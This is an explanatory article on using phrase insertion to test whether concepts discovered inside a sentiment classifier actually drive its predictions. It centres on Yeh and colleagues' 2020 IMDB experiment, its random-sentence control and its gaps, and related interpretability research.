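# Inserting Retrieved Phrases to Test Whether Discovered Concepts Drive a Sentiment Classifier

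## Concepts, sentiment classifiers and the question the test asks

The insertion test checks an explanation of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative. Some methods explain a classifier by searching inside it for "concepts" and showing people each concept as a set of phrases from real texts. One set may read like harsh criticism, another like praise. To run the test, an experimenter adds phrases from one set to many other texts and compares the change in the classifier's predictions with the change that random sentences cause. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Yeh, Kim and colleagues ran the test on film reviews as an extra check on their own method of finding concepts.

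### From a text to a score

A sentiment classifier takes a text and outputs a prediction score between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to the text being positive. A score of 0.95 means the classifier rates a film review as almost certainly positive, and 0.5 means it leans neither way. The classifier is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters until its scores agree with the labels on thousands of example reviews. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, the classifier can be accurate while its makers have little idea what it responds to.

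Several layers lie between the words and the score, each turning one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a given layer for a given text are called activations. Yeh and colleagues split the network into two parts at one layer, without changing what it computes. The lower part, Φ, turns a text x into activations Φ(x). The upper part, h, turns those activations into a probability for each class, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(Φ(x)). The text can affect the score only through the activations at that layer, so the layer is a reasonable place to look for whatever the prediction depends on.

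Many networks process a text in windows, which are short runs of consecutive words (ten in the 2020 experiment) that can overlap. For these networks, Φ(x) is a row of vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(x_T), one for each window. Which layer to cut at is partly subjective. Yeh and colleagues advise starting at the layer closest to the prediction and moving back until the user is satisfied with the concepts found. Layers near the output tend to represent more abstract concepts and cover longer stretches of text.

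### A concept as a direction

Each φ(x_t) is a point in a d-dimensional space, and these methods assume that a direction in that space can represent something many windows have in common. A concept vector c is a unit vector (a vector of length one) that points in such a direction.

The inner product ⟨φ(x_t), c⟩ measures how strongly a window matches the concept. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Yeh and colleagues also scale the activations to length one, so the inner product is the cosine of the angle between window and concept. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if a layer had only two dimensions and a window had the activation (0.6, 0.8), its match would be 0.6 with the concept (1, 0) and 0.8 with the concept (0, 1).

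A low product indicates little more than that the window is not close to the concept, so Yeh and colleagues set every product below a threshold β to zero. With β at 0.7, the 0.8 in the example would stay and the 0.6 would become zero. They then rescale each window's vector of values to length one and concatenate the vectors. For m concepts and T windows, this gives T × m numbers, the concept scores of the text, written v(x).

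The discovery method returns each concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, without a name. It can also supply the windows nearest to that vector, called the retrieved phrases, and a reader looks through them and guesses what they share. Yeh and colleagues call this ostensive definition, like explaining "red" by pointing at red things. A name like "harsh criticism" is therefore a reader's conjecture about a vector, based on a limited list of examples. The search procedure also explicitly rewards vectors whose nearest windows lie close to them and penalises vectors that resemble one another, so the list is likely to look tidy for a reason unrelated to the classifier's decisions.

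### How much the concepts account for

Given a set of concepts, one can ask how much of the classifier's accuracy survives if the concept scores are all there is to go on. Yeh and colleagues call the answer completeness. They discard the activations, keep v(x), and train a small network g to rebuild activations from the scores. The rebuilt activations go into the classifier's own upper part h, and the experimenter counts how often the answer matches the true label y:

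$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g P\left[\,y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\,\right]-a_r}{P\left[\,y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\right]-a_r}$$

The numerator is the accuracy of the best available g minus a_r, the accuracy of random guessing. The denominator is the accuracy of the intact classifier minus a_r. If a classifier is right on 90% of reviews, guessing is right on 50%, and the concept scores alone give 86%, completeness is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.

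Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't be determined by examining each concept separately. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose input is m independent coin flips and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Each flip is a concept. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the output, so any m − 1 of the concepts have a completeness of 0, and all m together have a completeness of 1.

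That leaves the question of how to divide the credit. ConceptSHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for splitting a joint payoff among players. For concept c_i in the full set C,

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

The ConceptSHAP of c_i is the average rise in completeness when c_i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one by one. If concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, B alone 0.5, and the two together 0.9, then A adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its ConceptSHAP is 0.5. B gets 0.4 by the same reasoning, and the shares sum to 0.9. In the coin-flip model, each concept gets 1/m, although none is useful alone. Two concepts that duplicate each other split the credit, so a concept with a small share may still represent something the classifier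 needs.

These numbers don't show whether a concept is associated with praise or complaint. Two concepts with opposite associations can have the same ConceptSHAP because both help to recover the label. A more serious problem is that a concept's score can be predictive even if the classifier doesn't use the concept. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, concede that even a random direction yields concept scores that contain predictive information, simply because the scores are projections of the input. Completeness measures what can be inferred from the concepts, but not whether the classifier makes its predictions that way.

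### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it this way and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the worrying example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

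Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do. Sun warns that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. The work concerns highlighted words and written rationales, but the warning applies to concept vectors with little change.

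Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that tests of faithfulness not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who could tell whether it was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Asking readers whether a list of phrases "makes sense" therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also recommend against using human-provided labels, because a good explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Completeness doesn't follow this second recommendation, because it counts agreement with the true label. A set of concepts could match the classifier's accuracy, make mistakes on entirely different reviews, and still score 1.

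Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will diverge from it somewhere. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task and which inputs. They give film-review sentiment as an example of a task where a method might do well even if it fails on others.

### How phrases can mislead

A coherent list of phrases proves little. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 single neurons in the language model BERT. Two annotators both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets. The researchers then repeated the procedure for 33 random directions in the activation space, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. Both found one in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences,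 so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that are close together in BERT's activation space resemble one another, and almost any direction will have some cluster of similar sentences at its far end.

The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in sentences from the website Quora, but to historical events, or perhaps opening dates, in sentences from Wikipedia. A reader who saw only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron the wrong name. The annotated sample is small, but more recent work supports the same conclusion.

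Much of that work concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with random parameters. In many settings, especially with larger models, automatic ratings of how well a description fits a direction's activations were close to those for trained models. The directions from random models tended to respond to single words, so the ratings did not capture a real difference in abstraction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the autoencoder, rather than the language model, at or near random values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The partly random autoencoders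 also matched the full ones (0.73 against 0.72) on a test that edits the activations and measures the effect on the output, which is a reason to include a baseline even when a test intervenes on the model.

What activates a direction can also differ from the direction's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Across several language models, descriptions drawn from activating texts were generally better than descriptions drawn from the output at capturing what activates a direction, but worse at capturing its effect on the output.

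A discovery method applied to film reviews might return a vector whose nearest phrases all sound like an angry viewer, and a reader might label it "harsh criticism". The upper part of the classifier may still largely ignore that vector, with the score depending on something else that tends to occur in the same reviews. The nearest phrases would be the same whether or not the classifier used the vector.

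*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures readability and faithfulness separately. It measures readability by how similar in meaning the top-matching pieces of text are, and faithfulness by how much the output changes when the activations are disturbed along the concept. The insertion test is closer to the faithfulness measurement, except that the experimenter changes the text and the network computes its activations from it as usual.

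### The logic in one example

Suppose the classifier scores a lukewarm review at 0.55. One phrase that Yeh and colleagues retrieved for a critical-sounding concept is "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". The test is to add that phrase and a few others for the same concept to the end of the review, then run the classifier again. If the concept does represent criticism, and if the classifier treats it as a sign of a negative review, the score should fall. The shift is the score after insertion minus the score before, so a fall to 0.20 would be a shift of −0.35.

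On its own that figure is hard to interpret. The review is now longer and ends in broken-off fragments, and the classifier might score any text lower after such treatment. The experimenter therefore runs a random-sentence control, adding randomly chosen sentences to the original review instead. If the score is now 0.52, most of the fall depends on which words were added. The control-adjusted shift is the mean score after concept insertion minus the mean score after control insertion, taken over many reviews. For this single review it would be 0.20 − 0.52 = −0.32. If the random sentences had lowered the score to 0.22, almost none of the fall could be credited to the concept.

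This procedure is useful because it can show that an explanation is wrong. Before running the test, the experimenter can predict that inserting "harsh criticism" phrases will lower the sentiment score and inserting "praise" phrases will raise it. The measurement requires neither true labels nor a judgment about whether the phrases are coherent, so it avoids both practices that Jacovi and Goldberg object to. In the 2020 experiment, the average scores moved in the directions the phrases' wording suggested. However, the inserted words affect more than the concept vector.

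## The first experiment, on film reviews

Yeh and colleagues give the insertion test one paragraph near the end of their paper. Most of their evidence for the discovery method comes from two earlier experiments on images, one with synthetic shapes and one with photographs of animals. The film-review experiment is much smaller, with one classifier and one set of concepts. The classifier was modest even by 2020 standards, so the results are a poor guide to current language models.

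### The classifier and its data

The researchers trained a classifier, a convolutional network with four layers, on 37,500 reviews from the film website IMDB, each labelled positive or negative, and tested it on another 12,500. This kind of network slides small learned filters along the text, so an activation in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring words, and activations in each later layer depend on a longer stretch of text. The classifier's accuracy on the test reviews was 0.9.

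If each activation depends only on its own ten-word window, adding words to the end of a review doesn't change the activations for windows entirely within the original text. Only windows containing added words differ, including a few that span the old and new text. The upper part of the network then combines all the activations into one score. This makes it fairly easy to isolate the effect of the added words in a convolutional network.

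The search found four concepts, which together have a completeness of 0.97. If random guessing is right half the time and the classifier's accuracy is exactly 0.9, the concept scores alone recover the correct label for 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8% of reviews, only 1.2 percentage points below the classifier itself.

### Four concepts and their phrases

For each concept, Yeh and colleagues print three of the nearest windows and the twelve most frequent words among the nearest 500, leaving out common function words.

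Concept 1 is blunt criticism. The word "worst" occurs 168 times in its 500 windows, "awful" 42 times, "waste" 34 and "poorly" 26. The printed examples include the phrase about wasting time on a comment and "poorly constructed what comes across as interesting is the".

Concept 2 is also negative, but less direct. Its frequent words include "not" (58 times), "too" (23), "even" (19), "never" (14) and "doesn't" (11). The numerals 2 (16) and 1 (12) also appear, and the researchers take them to be low ratings. One of the concept's phrases is "i feel like i was ripped off and hollywood".

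The windows for concept 4 are full of praise. The word "excellent" occurs 50 times, "perfectly" and "wonderful" 19 times each, and "hilarious" 15 times. One of the printed windows ends with "as a masterpiece".

Concept 3 is the hardest to name. Its most frequent word, "movies", occurs only 19 times in 500 windows, and its other frequent words include "like", "see", "love", "good", "character" and "life". One of the three printed phrases is "male because marie has a crush on her attractive", and another ends with "movies i hate". The researchers say the concept seems to be about the plot, without open praise or criticism of the film, yet they class it as mostly positive.

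The researchers made all these interpretations themselves. They asked outside participants to judge concepts in both image experiments, but they report no such study for the film reviews.

The word counts also suggest what the test put into the reviews. Five windows drawn at random from concept 1's 500 contain "worst" 1.7 times on average. If no window contains the word twice, about 87% of such draws include it at least once, compared with 41% for "excellent" in concept 4. Inserting phrases for concept 1 therefore usually meant inserting "worst" along with some other words, while no word appears nearly as often in concept 3's windows.

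Two small discrepancies would puzzle anyone trying to reproduce this part. Every printed phrase has nine words, not ten, even counting the placeholders for words outside the classifier's vocabulary. The ConceptSHAP values for concepts 1 to 4 (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to 0.901, but by definition they should equal the completeness of the whole set, 0.97, when summed. The researchers estimated the values by regression, which may explain the gap. Neither discrepancy affects the prediction scores.

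### The insertion and its results

For each concept, the researchers drew five windows at random from the nearest 500 and appended them to the end of every test review. Judging by the printed phrases, this added about 45 words of disconnected fragments to each review. They then ran the classifier on the lengthened reviews and averaged its scores. For the control, they appended five random sentences instead.

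Yeh and colleagues report the mean scores in the table below. The shifts and control-adjusted shifts are arithmetic on those means.

| Text added to every test review | Mean prediction score | Shift (arithmetic) | Control-adjusted shift (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | | |
| Five random sentences | 0.498 | −0.018 | |
| Concept 1, blunt criticism | 0.103 | −0.413 | −0.395 |
| Concept 2, indirect negative comment | 0.364 | −0.152 | −0.134 |
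| Concept 3, plot and mild approval | 0.594 | +0.078 | +0.096 |
| Concept 4, strong praise | 0.678 | +0.162 | +0.180 |

The starting mean of 0.516 could come from an even mix of scores near 0 and scores near 1, so it doesn't imply that the classifier was undecided about most reviews. The random sentences lowered the mean slightly. Subtracting their effect makes the two negative shifts a little smaller and the two positive shifts a little larger. The smallest of the four concept shifts, +0.078, is more than four times the size of the random sentences' effect.

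Concept 1 had by far the largest effect. Its mean score was 0.103, so at most 20.6% of the reviews can still have scored 0.5 or more, since a larger group would have pulled the mean above 0.103. If half the test reviews were positive, a classifier with 90% accuracy must have rated at least 40% of the reviews positive before the insertion. In that case, the added phrases turned at least 19% of all reviews from positive to negative, which is nearly half of those the classifier had rated positive. The means for the other concepts are too close to 0.5 to show whether any reviews changed class.

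The directions of change match the researchers' readings of the phrases. For concepts 1, 2 and 4, this is a real success for the explanation, though not a very surprising one given the words involved. The result for concept 3 is more interesting but less convincing. Someone who saw only its printed phrases might reasonably have predicted no change, and the researchers don't say whether they classed it as mostly positive before or after they saw its score rise. If they did so before, the test confirmed a reading that was far from obvious, but if they did so after, the result may have influenced the reading.

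The sizes of the shifts put the concepts in a different order from ConceptSHAP, which ranks concept 2 above concept 1.

The film-review experiment also lacks a comparison with other discovery methods. On images, the researchers compared their concepts with those from two simpler methods, principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most) and k-means clustering (which groups nearby activations). They report no insertion test for either method on the reviews. Four concepts from a simpler method might have produced shifts just as large, and in that case the shifts would not be a reason to prefer this discovery method.

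The researchers take the results to suggest that the concept score "is highly related to" how the model makes its predictions, and that it "may be used to manipulate the prediction". The results do show that someone can manipulate the classifier by adding these phrases. The first conclusion is less direct, because the researchers changed the text rather than the concept score itself. They don't report the concept scores of the lengthened reviews, so a reader has to assume that phrases chosen for concept 1 raised its score and left the other three mostly unchanged. The phrases probably did raise the score for concept 1, since the researchers picked them for their closeness to its vector, but they may also have raised another concept's score, because a phrase can be close to two vectors at once.

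### How the control came about

The original experiment did not include the control. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the test an interesting idea but thought it needed a control, and suggested appending five random words to see whether "going out of distribution" had a large effect by itself. A text is out of distribution if it is unlike those the model was trained on, and a film review that ends in five broken fragments probably is. The reviewer was also uneasy about the experiments more generally, and asked how the researchers had selected them and why they had not reported the results more fully.

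Yeh and colleagues replied with a new measurement. When they inserted five random "subsentences", the mean score went from 0.516 to 0.498, and they concluded that off-distribution input had not caused the shifts. The reviewer marked the point as addressed, and the meta-review recommended accepting the paper and called the response to the reviewers' doubts convincing.

Adding five pieces of arbitrary text to every review barely moved the mean, so awkward additions in general can't explain a fall to 0.103. That is enough to answer the question as the reviewer put it, although individual reviews may still have changed a lot in ways that cancelled out in the average. The reviewer suggested adding random words as a control, but the researchers added random sentences. Whether random sentences are the right comparison is a separate question.

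The control texts may not have been whole sentences. The researchers wrote "5 random sentences" in the published paper but "subsentences" in their reply, and elsewhere the paper uses "sub-sentence" for a window, one of the parts into which the method divides a text. If the control texts were random windows, they had the same length as the retrieved phrases and broke off in the same way. If they were whole sentences, they may have been longer and were certainly better formed, so the conditions differed in more than the choice of concept.

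An earlier preprint has the same starting mean and the same four scores after insertion, but it doesn't include the control with random sentences. The later preprint of Yeh and colleagues describes the control in the same words as the conference proceedings. All three versions state the conclusion in almost the same words, so the researchers had settled on their interpretation before they had the measurement that best supports it, and they kept it afterwards. Only the proceedings and the later preprint can be cited for the control.

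### Details that the paper leaves open

The researchers leave out several details needed to repeat the experiment exactly. They don't say whether they took the random sentences used as controls from the training reviews, the test reviews or somewhere else, how long these sentences were, or whether they excluded ones with strong opinions. The paper describes nearest neighbours in general as coming from the training data, so the classifier had probably been trained on reviews containing the retrieved phrases. It is unknown whether this was also true of the random sentences.

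The researchers also don't make clear how often they drew new phrases. They write that they "randomly append 5 nearest neighbors" to all the test reviews, which could mean a fresh draw for each review or one draw for all 12,500. The mean of 0.103 reflects nearly all of concept 1's 500 windows if they drew afresh each time, but only five phrases if they drew once. In that case, another five might have given a noticeably different figure, especially for concept 3, whose windows have so little in common. A single set of five sentences in the control could likewise happen to lean towards praise or complaint. Some of the 500 windows may also be duplicates, since a longer list of examples for concept 1 repeats the phrase about wasting time on a comment.

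The paper also doesn't explain how phrases were added to long reviews. Its definition of completeness treats the number of windows T as fixed, which suggests that the classifier took texts of one set length, with short reviews padded and long ones cut. A review already at the limit has no room for five more phrases. Either the added text was cut off, so the review's score could not change, or the researchers removed some of the original words to make room, so the shift includes the effect of losing them.

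The reported means put a rough limit on the first possibility. If some share of the reviews lost all the added text and kept a mean score of 0.516, they would contribute 0.516 times that share to the overall mean. Since the overall mean was 0.103, the share can't have been more than about 20%. A share within that limit could still have diluted all four shifts somewhat, and the limit would change if long reviews tended to score higher or lower than short ones. The means don't provide a comparable check on the second possibility.

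Finally, Yeh and colleagues report only means. They give no standard deviations or confidence intervals, no count of the reviews that changed class, and no separate figures for positive and negative reviews. The rise of 0.078 for concept 3 could be a small rise in nearly every review or a large rise in a few, which would be quite different findings about the classifier. The experiment also rests on one trained network and one search for concepts, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if either were repeated. Computing time was hardly an obstacle, since finding the concepts and calculating ConceptSHAP for the film reviews took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the insertion test only requires the trained classifier to score the lengthened reviews.

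The code might contain the missing details. The first author's GitHub account, chihkuanyeh, lists a repository called concept_exp as the paper's code release. Another release uses the paper's earlier title, *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The instructions for that release, *concept explanations*, cover the synthetic-image and animal-photograph experiments but don't mention the film reviews.

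## Retrieving phrases that stand for a concept

An insertion test starts with a list of phrases for each concept. The classifier receives these phrases, not the concept vector, which is used only to choose them. If the phrases share something besides the concept, the shift in the classifier's output will include the effect of that too.

### How the 2020 method learns its vectors

In the method of Yeh and colleagues, the user sets the number of concepts, m. Gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers in small steps, then adjusts the m vectors together with g, the small network that rebuilds activations from concept scores. The classifier's own parameters stay fixed. The search maximises

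$$\underbrace{\log h_y\big(g(v(x))\big)}_{\text{recovery}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\frac{1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{x_t\in T_k}\langle\phi(x_t),c_k\rangle}_{\text{closeness}}-\lambda_2\underbrace{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\langle c_j,c_k\rangle}_{\text{similarity}}$$

with the recovery term averaged over the training texts.

The recovery term is the log probability that the upper part h assigns to the correct label y when given only the rebuilt activations. It stands in for completeness, which gradient descent can't optimize because a count of correct answers changes in jumps. Yeh and colleagues compare this to a topic model, in which each part of a text belongs to a mixture of topics and the topics determine the label.

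Used alone, the recovery term could produce vectors that preserve the right information in a form nobody can read. The closeness term is meant to prevent this. It is the average inner product between each vector c_k and the windows in T_k, the set of K windows nearest to it. The similarity term is the average inner product between pairs of vectors, and subtracting it discourages duplicate concepts. Opposite vectors have a product of −1, so opposed concepts raise the total score more than unrelated ones do. In a sentiment classifier, this may favour a set of concepts that divides into praise and complaint.

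In the image experiments by Yeh and colleagues, completeness was much lower without the recovery term, so tight groups of neighbours are not enough for high completeness. The similarity term didn't remove all duplicates. The search on animal photographs began with 70 concepts, and the researchers had to delete one vector from each pair with a product above 0.95, which left 53.

K is half the average class size, which is 9,375 windows per concept for 37,500 training reviews in two classes. The 500 windows used in the insertion test are about the closest 5% of those, so they are more extreme than most of the text used to learn the vector.

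### From a vector to a pool

To retrieve phrases, the experimenter runs a collection of texts through the lower part of the classifier, takes the inner product of each window's activation with the concept vector, and sorts the windows by the result, from highest to lowest. The experimenter then draws the test phrases from the top of the list.

If windows advance one word at a time, neighbouring ones share nine of their ten words, so a single striking sentence can take up several places in the pool. For the photographs, Yeh and colleagues displayed only the closest patch from each image. They mention no such step for the reviews, but taking at most one window per review would be sensible.

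### Other ways to find concepts

The insertion test can use concepts from any discovery method that can identify matching text. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It cuts texts into excerpts, stacks the excerpts' activations into a matrix A, and approximates it as A ≈ UWᵀ. The columns of W are the concepts, and U gives the amount of each concept in each excerpt. Neither U nor W has negative entries, so concepts can only add to one another, not cancel.

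The researchers checked the results on beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, they chose whichever of 20 concepts best located the marked passages. Averaged over the four aspects, the chosen concept found 58.4% of the marked text, but only 40.6% of the text it picked out lay inside the marks, so more than half belonged to something other than that aspect. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the concepts using the same marks they scored them on.

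*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduces LACOAT, a method whose unit is the single word in context. LACOAT takes the activations of up to 20 occurrences of each word and repeatedly merges the closest ones into clusters, each of which is a concept. For film-review sentiment, it forms 400 clusters. In a study with four annotators, the majority judged LACOAT's chosen concept fitting for 48 of 50 predictions, though agreement between annotators was only fair. Subtracting a cluster's average activation changed up to 46% of a model's predictions, depending on the task. Word clusters are awkward for an insertion test, however, because the experimenter must decide how much of each surrounding sentence to take.

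*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, which uses language models in the search for phrases that stand for a concept. One language model summarises each concept from the texts that match it best. Another reads the summary and highlights the words it should apply to in further texts. Further training penalises any mismatch between the highlights and the concept's real activations. This makes the concepts easier to describe, but the method trains a new classifier whose predictions depend entirely on its concept scores. Its phrases therefore explain that classifier and can't be used to explain an existing one.

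Sun and colleagues also compared several methods, with 20 concepts each, on IMDB film reviews. They measured how many concepts had a clear meaning and how many were distinct from the rest. They also gave people four examples at a time and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Method | Clear meaning | Distinct | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
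| 2020 method, Yeh and colleagues | 40% | 30% | 63.3% |
| COCKATIEL, Jourdan and colleagues | 35% | 40% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept, Sun and colleagues | 65% | 65% | 90.0% |

ECO-Concept has an advantage on the first two measures because its training rewards concepts that a language model can summarise. The intruder test is fairer because it used human judges. The 2020 method does worse here than the tidy lists printed by Yeh and colleagues would suggest, but they set it to find 4 concepts in a small convolutional network, while here it was set to find 20 in RoBERTa, a larger language model. Asking for many concepts may well produce more that are unclear or redundant.

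Sparse autoencoders are the other main alternative. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) adapts them to classifiers with a method called ClassifSAE. The method trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier, which is trained to reproduce the original model's decisions from a limited subset of the autoencoder's directions. This pushes the relevant concepts into that subset. A further penalty discourages any direction from being active in too many texts.

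The coherence score measures how similar in meaning the texts that activate the same concept are, in standard deviations above the average pair of texts. ClassifSAE scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on seven language models, averaged over four datasets including IMDB. The 2020 method scored between 0.19 and 0.39, and ClassifSAE beat it on every model except the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, also a newer technique, beat the 2020 method on the three smallest models but did worse on the four largest.

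An experimenter who picks the method with the most readable phrases may end up testing concepts that matter less to the classifier. HI-Concept, one of the methods in the same comparison, trains its concepts to have a strong effect on predictions. On the language model GPT-J, removing one of its concepts changed the predicted class for 26% of the texts in which the concept was active, compared with 3% for the 2020 method. But texts that shared a HI-Concept concept were hardly more alike than average (0.06, compared with 0.26 for the 2020 method).

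### Four choices that shape the phrases

The choice of layer affects whether the phrases share a sentiment. In an example Yu and colleagues give from RoBERTa trained on film-review sentiment, the cluster for an influential negative word in the lowest layer contained both favourable and unfavourable comparative and superlative adjectives. In a middle layer, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, 95% of the clusters drew at least 90% of their members from reviews with the same label. Phrases from a late layer are therefore likely to change the score, but they may show little more than that the classifier can tell praise from complaint. Phrases from an early layer can be more specific, but if they mix praise with complaint, their effects may cancel out when averaged.

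In a convolutional network, the layer also largely determines the window length, since each activation depends on a fixed number of neighbouring words. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, an activation at one word can depend on words anywhere in the text. For example, in "I would never call it a masterpiece", the activation at "masterpiece" may reflect the word "never". An experimenter who cuts the phrase to "a masterpiece" would then insert praise based on an activation that came from criticism.

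Jourdan and colleagues avoid this problem by running each excerpt through the model separately. They use whole texts or sentences of at least six words, and also consider clauses, but advise against units of one or two words because their meaning is too unfocused. ClassifSAE takes one activation for the whole text, so its nearest neighbours are complete reviews, which are too long to append five at a time.

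A pool of fixed size does not adjust for how common a concept is. If a corpus contains only 100 clear examples of a rare complaint, the other 400 windows in a pool of 500 will be something else. Jourdan and colleagues count a concept as present in the 10% of excerpts where its coefficient is highest, but this share is also fixed. Le Bail and colleagues instead cluster the activation values into a high group and a low group, so the cutoff depends on the data. With this rule, a concept from the 2020 method was active in 23% to 38% of texts on average, depending on the model. The few highest-scoring phrases may not represent such a broad concept well. Reporting the lowest inner product in any pool is a simple precaution.

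Finally, the experimenter must choose which texts to take the windows from. Training texts are plentiful, which matters because Yu and colleagues found that their clusters became sparse and incoherent with fewer than 1,000 texts. But a classifier may respond unusually strongly to phrases from its training data, so held-out texts give a cleaner test. If the phrases are inserted into those same held-out reviews, no review should receive a phrase taken from itself. The experimenter should also check whether the method filters texts by class. Jourdan and colleagues build the concepts for a class only from texts that the model assigns to that class, so even a random excerpt from those texts may push the score in the expected direction.

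### Phrases that carry more than the concept

Some retrieved phrases could move the sentiment score for reasons unrelated to the concept they are meant to represent. Yeh and colleagues print three phrases for concept 3, which they read as mostly positive. One of them, "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate", contains a favourable comparison, a strong negative word and a reference to television. A longer list of neighbours for concept 2, the indirect negative comments, includes "but this thing is watchable if only for bela", which is at least partly a recommendation.

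This follows from the geometry. If an activation and the concept vector both have length one and their inner product is 0.8, the part of the activation at right angles to the concept has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Even at 0.95, that part has length 0.31. The upper part of the classifier receives the whole activation, including what is unrelated to the concept. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues show concepts whose neighbours had an average inner product above 0.8, but they give no such figure for the film reviews.

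Using many phrases helps only if the content unrelated to the concept varies. In a large pool, one phrase's mention of television and another's mention of an actor should roughly cancel out. Content that most of the phrases share, such as a particular word or an informal tone, stays in the average however many phrases are used.

COCKATIEL can help identify which words are responsible for a match by removing one word at a time and measuring how far the concept's coefficient falls. The same procedure works with an inner product in place of the coefficient. If removing "hate" from the phrase about sequels left the match unchanged, the experimenter would know that the concept doesn't require this strongly negative word, and could replace the phrase with another from the pool.

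### Phrases that depend on the corpus

The retrieved phrases also depend on which texts the experimenter searches. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. The neuron that seemed to respond to song meanings on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia had another pattern in novels, where its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

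They trace this partly to how BERT arranges its activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences farthest along a direction in one collection can be far from those farthest along it in another.

The researchers tested whether any directions keep their meaning across collections by dividing each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and tracking how often common words occurred from one group to the next. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9% showed a steady change in all four collections. Some directions seem to have a general meaning, but a list from one collection rarely reveals which ones.

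The BERT model in this study was not trained on a particular task, and training for sentiment may give the directions a more stable meaning. If a classifier will only process film reviews, its concepts may only need to hold within film reviews. The risk is greater when someone retrieves phrases from one kind of text and inserts them into another, or draws conclusions about texts the search didn't cover.

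### Checking the phrases before inserting them

The quickest check is to read a random sample of the pool. If 10% of the windows don't fit the concept, a random sample of 30 will include at least one misfit about 96% of the time, compared with 27% for a sample of three. The three nearest windows are even less likely to include one, since misfits are more likely to lie farther down the list. Another useful check is to look for windows that appear in several concepts' pools. In the Quora data, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of sentences most unlike the rest supplied 48% of all the top places, so a few odd sentences can represent many different directions.

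The experimenter can then retrieve phrases for the same vector from a second corpus. If the classifier scores film reviews, for example, the second corpus could be product reviews. If readers give both lists of phrases the same name, and inserting phrases from either list moves the score in the same direction, the name is less likely to depend on the choice of corpus. If the lists differ, the original name may still be right for film reviews, but the experimenter should not use it more widely.

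Someone other than the experimenter should name the phrases, without knowing which concept they came from or how they affect the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of top sentences with random sets and didn't tell their annotators which were which. Having several annotators is important because people differ in how many patterns they report. Their six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. The random sets also give some idea of how readily people find patterns where there are none.

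A language model can name some of the concepts, but it needs the same precautions. When Yu and colleagues included the classifier's predicted label in the prompt, the language model's explanation connected the concept to that label even when the label was wrong, so they left the label out of the prompt.

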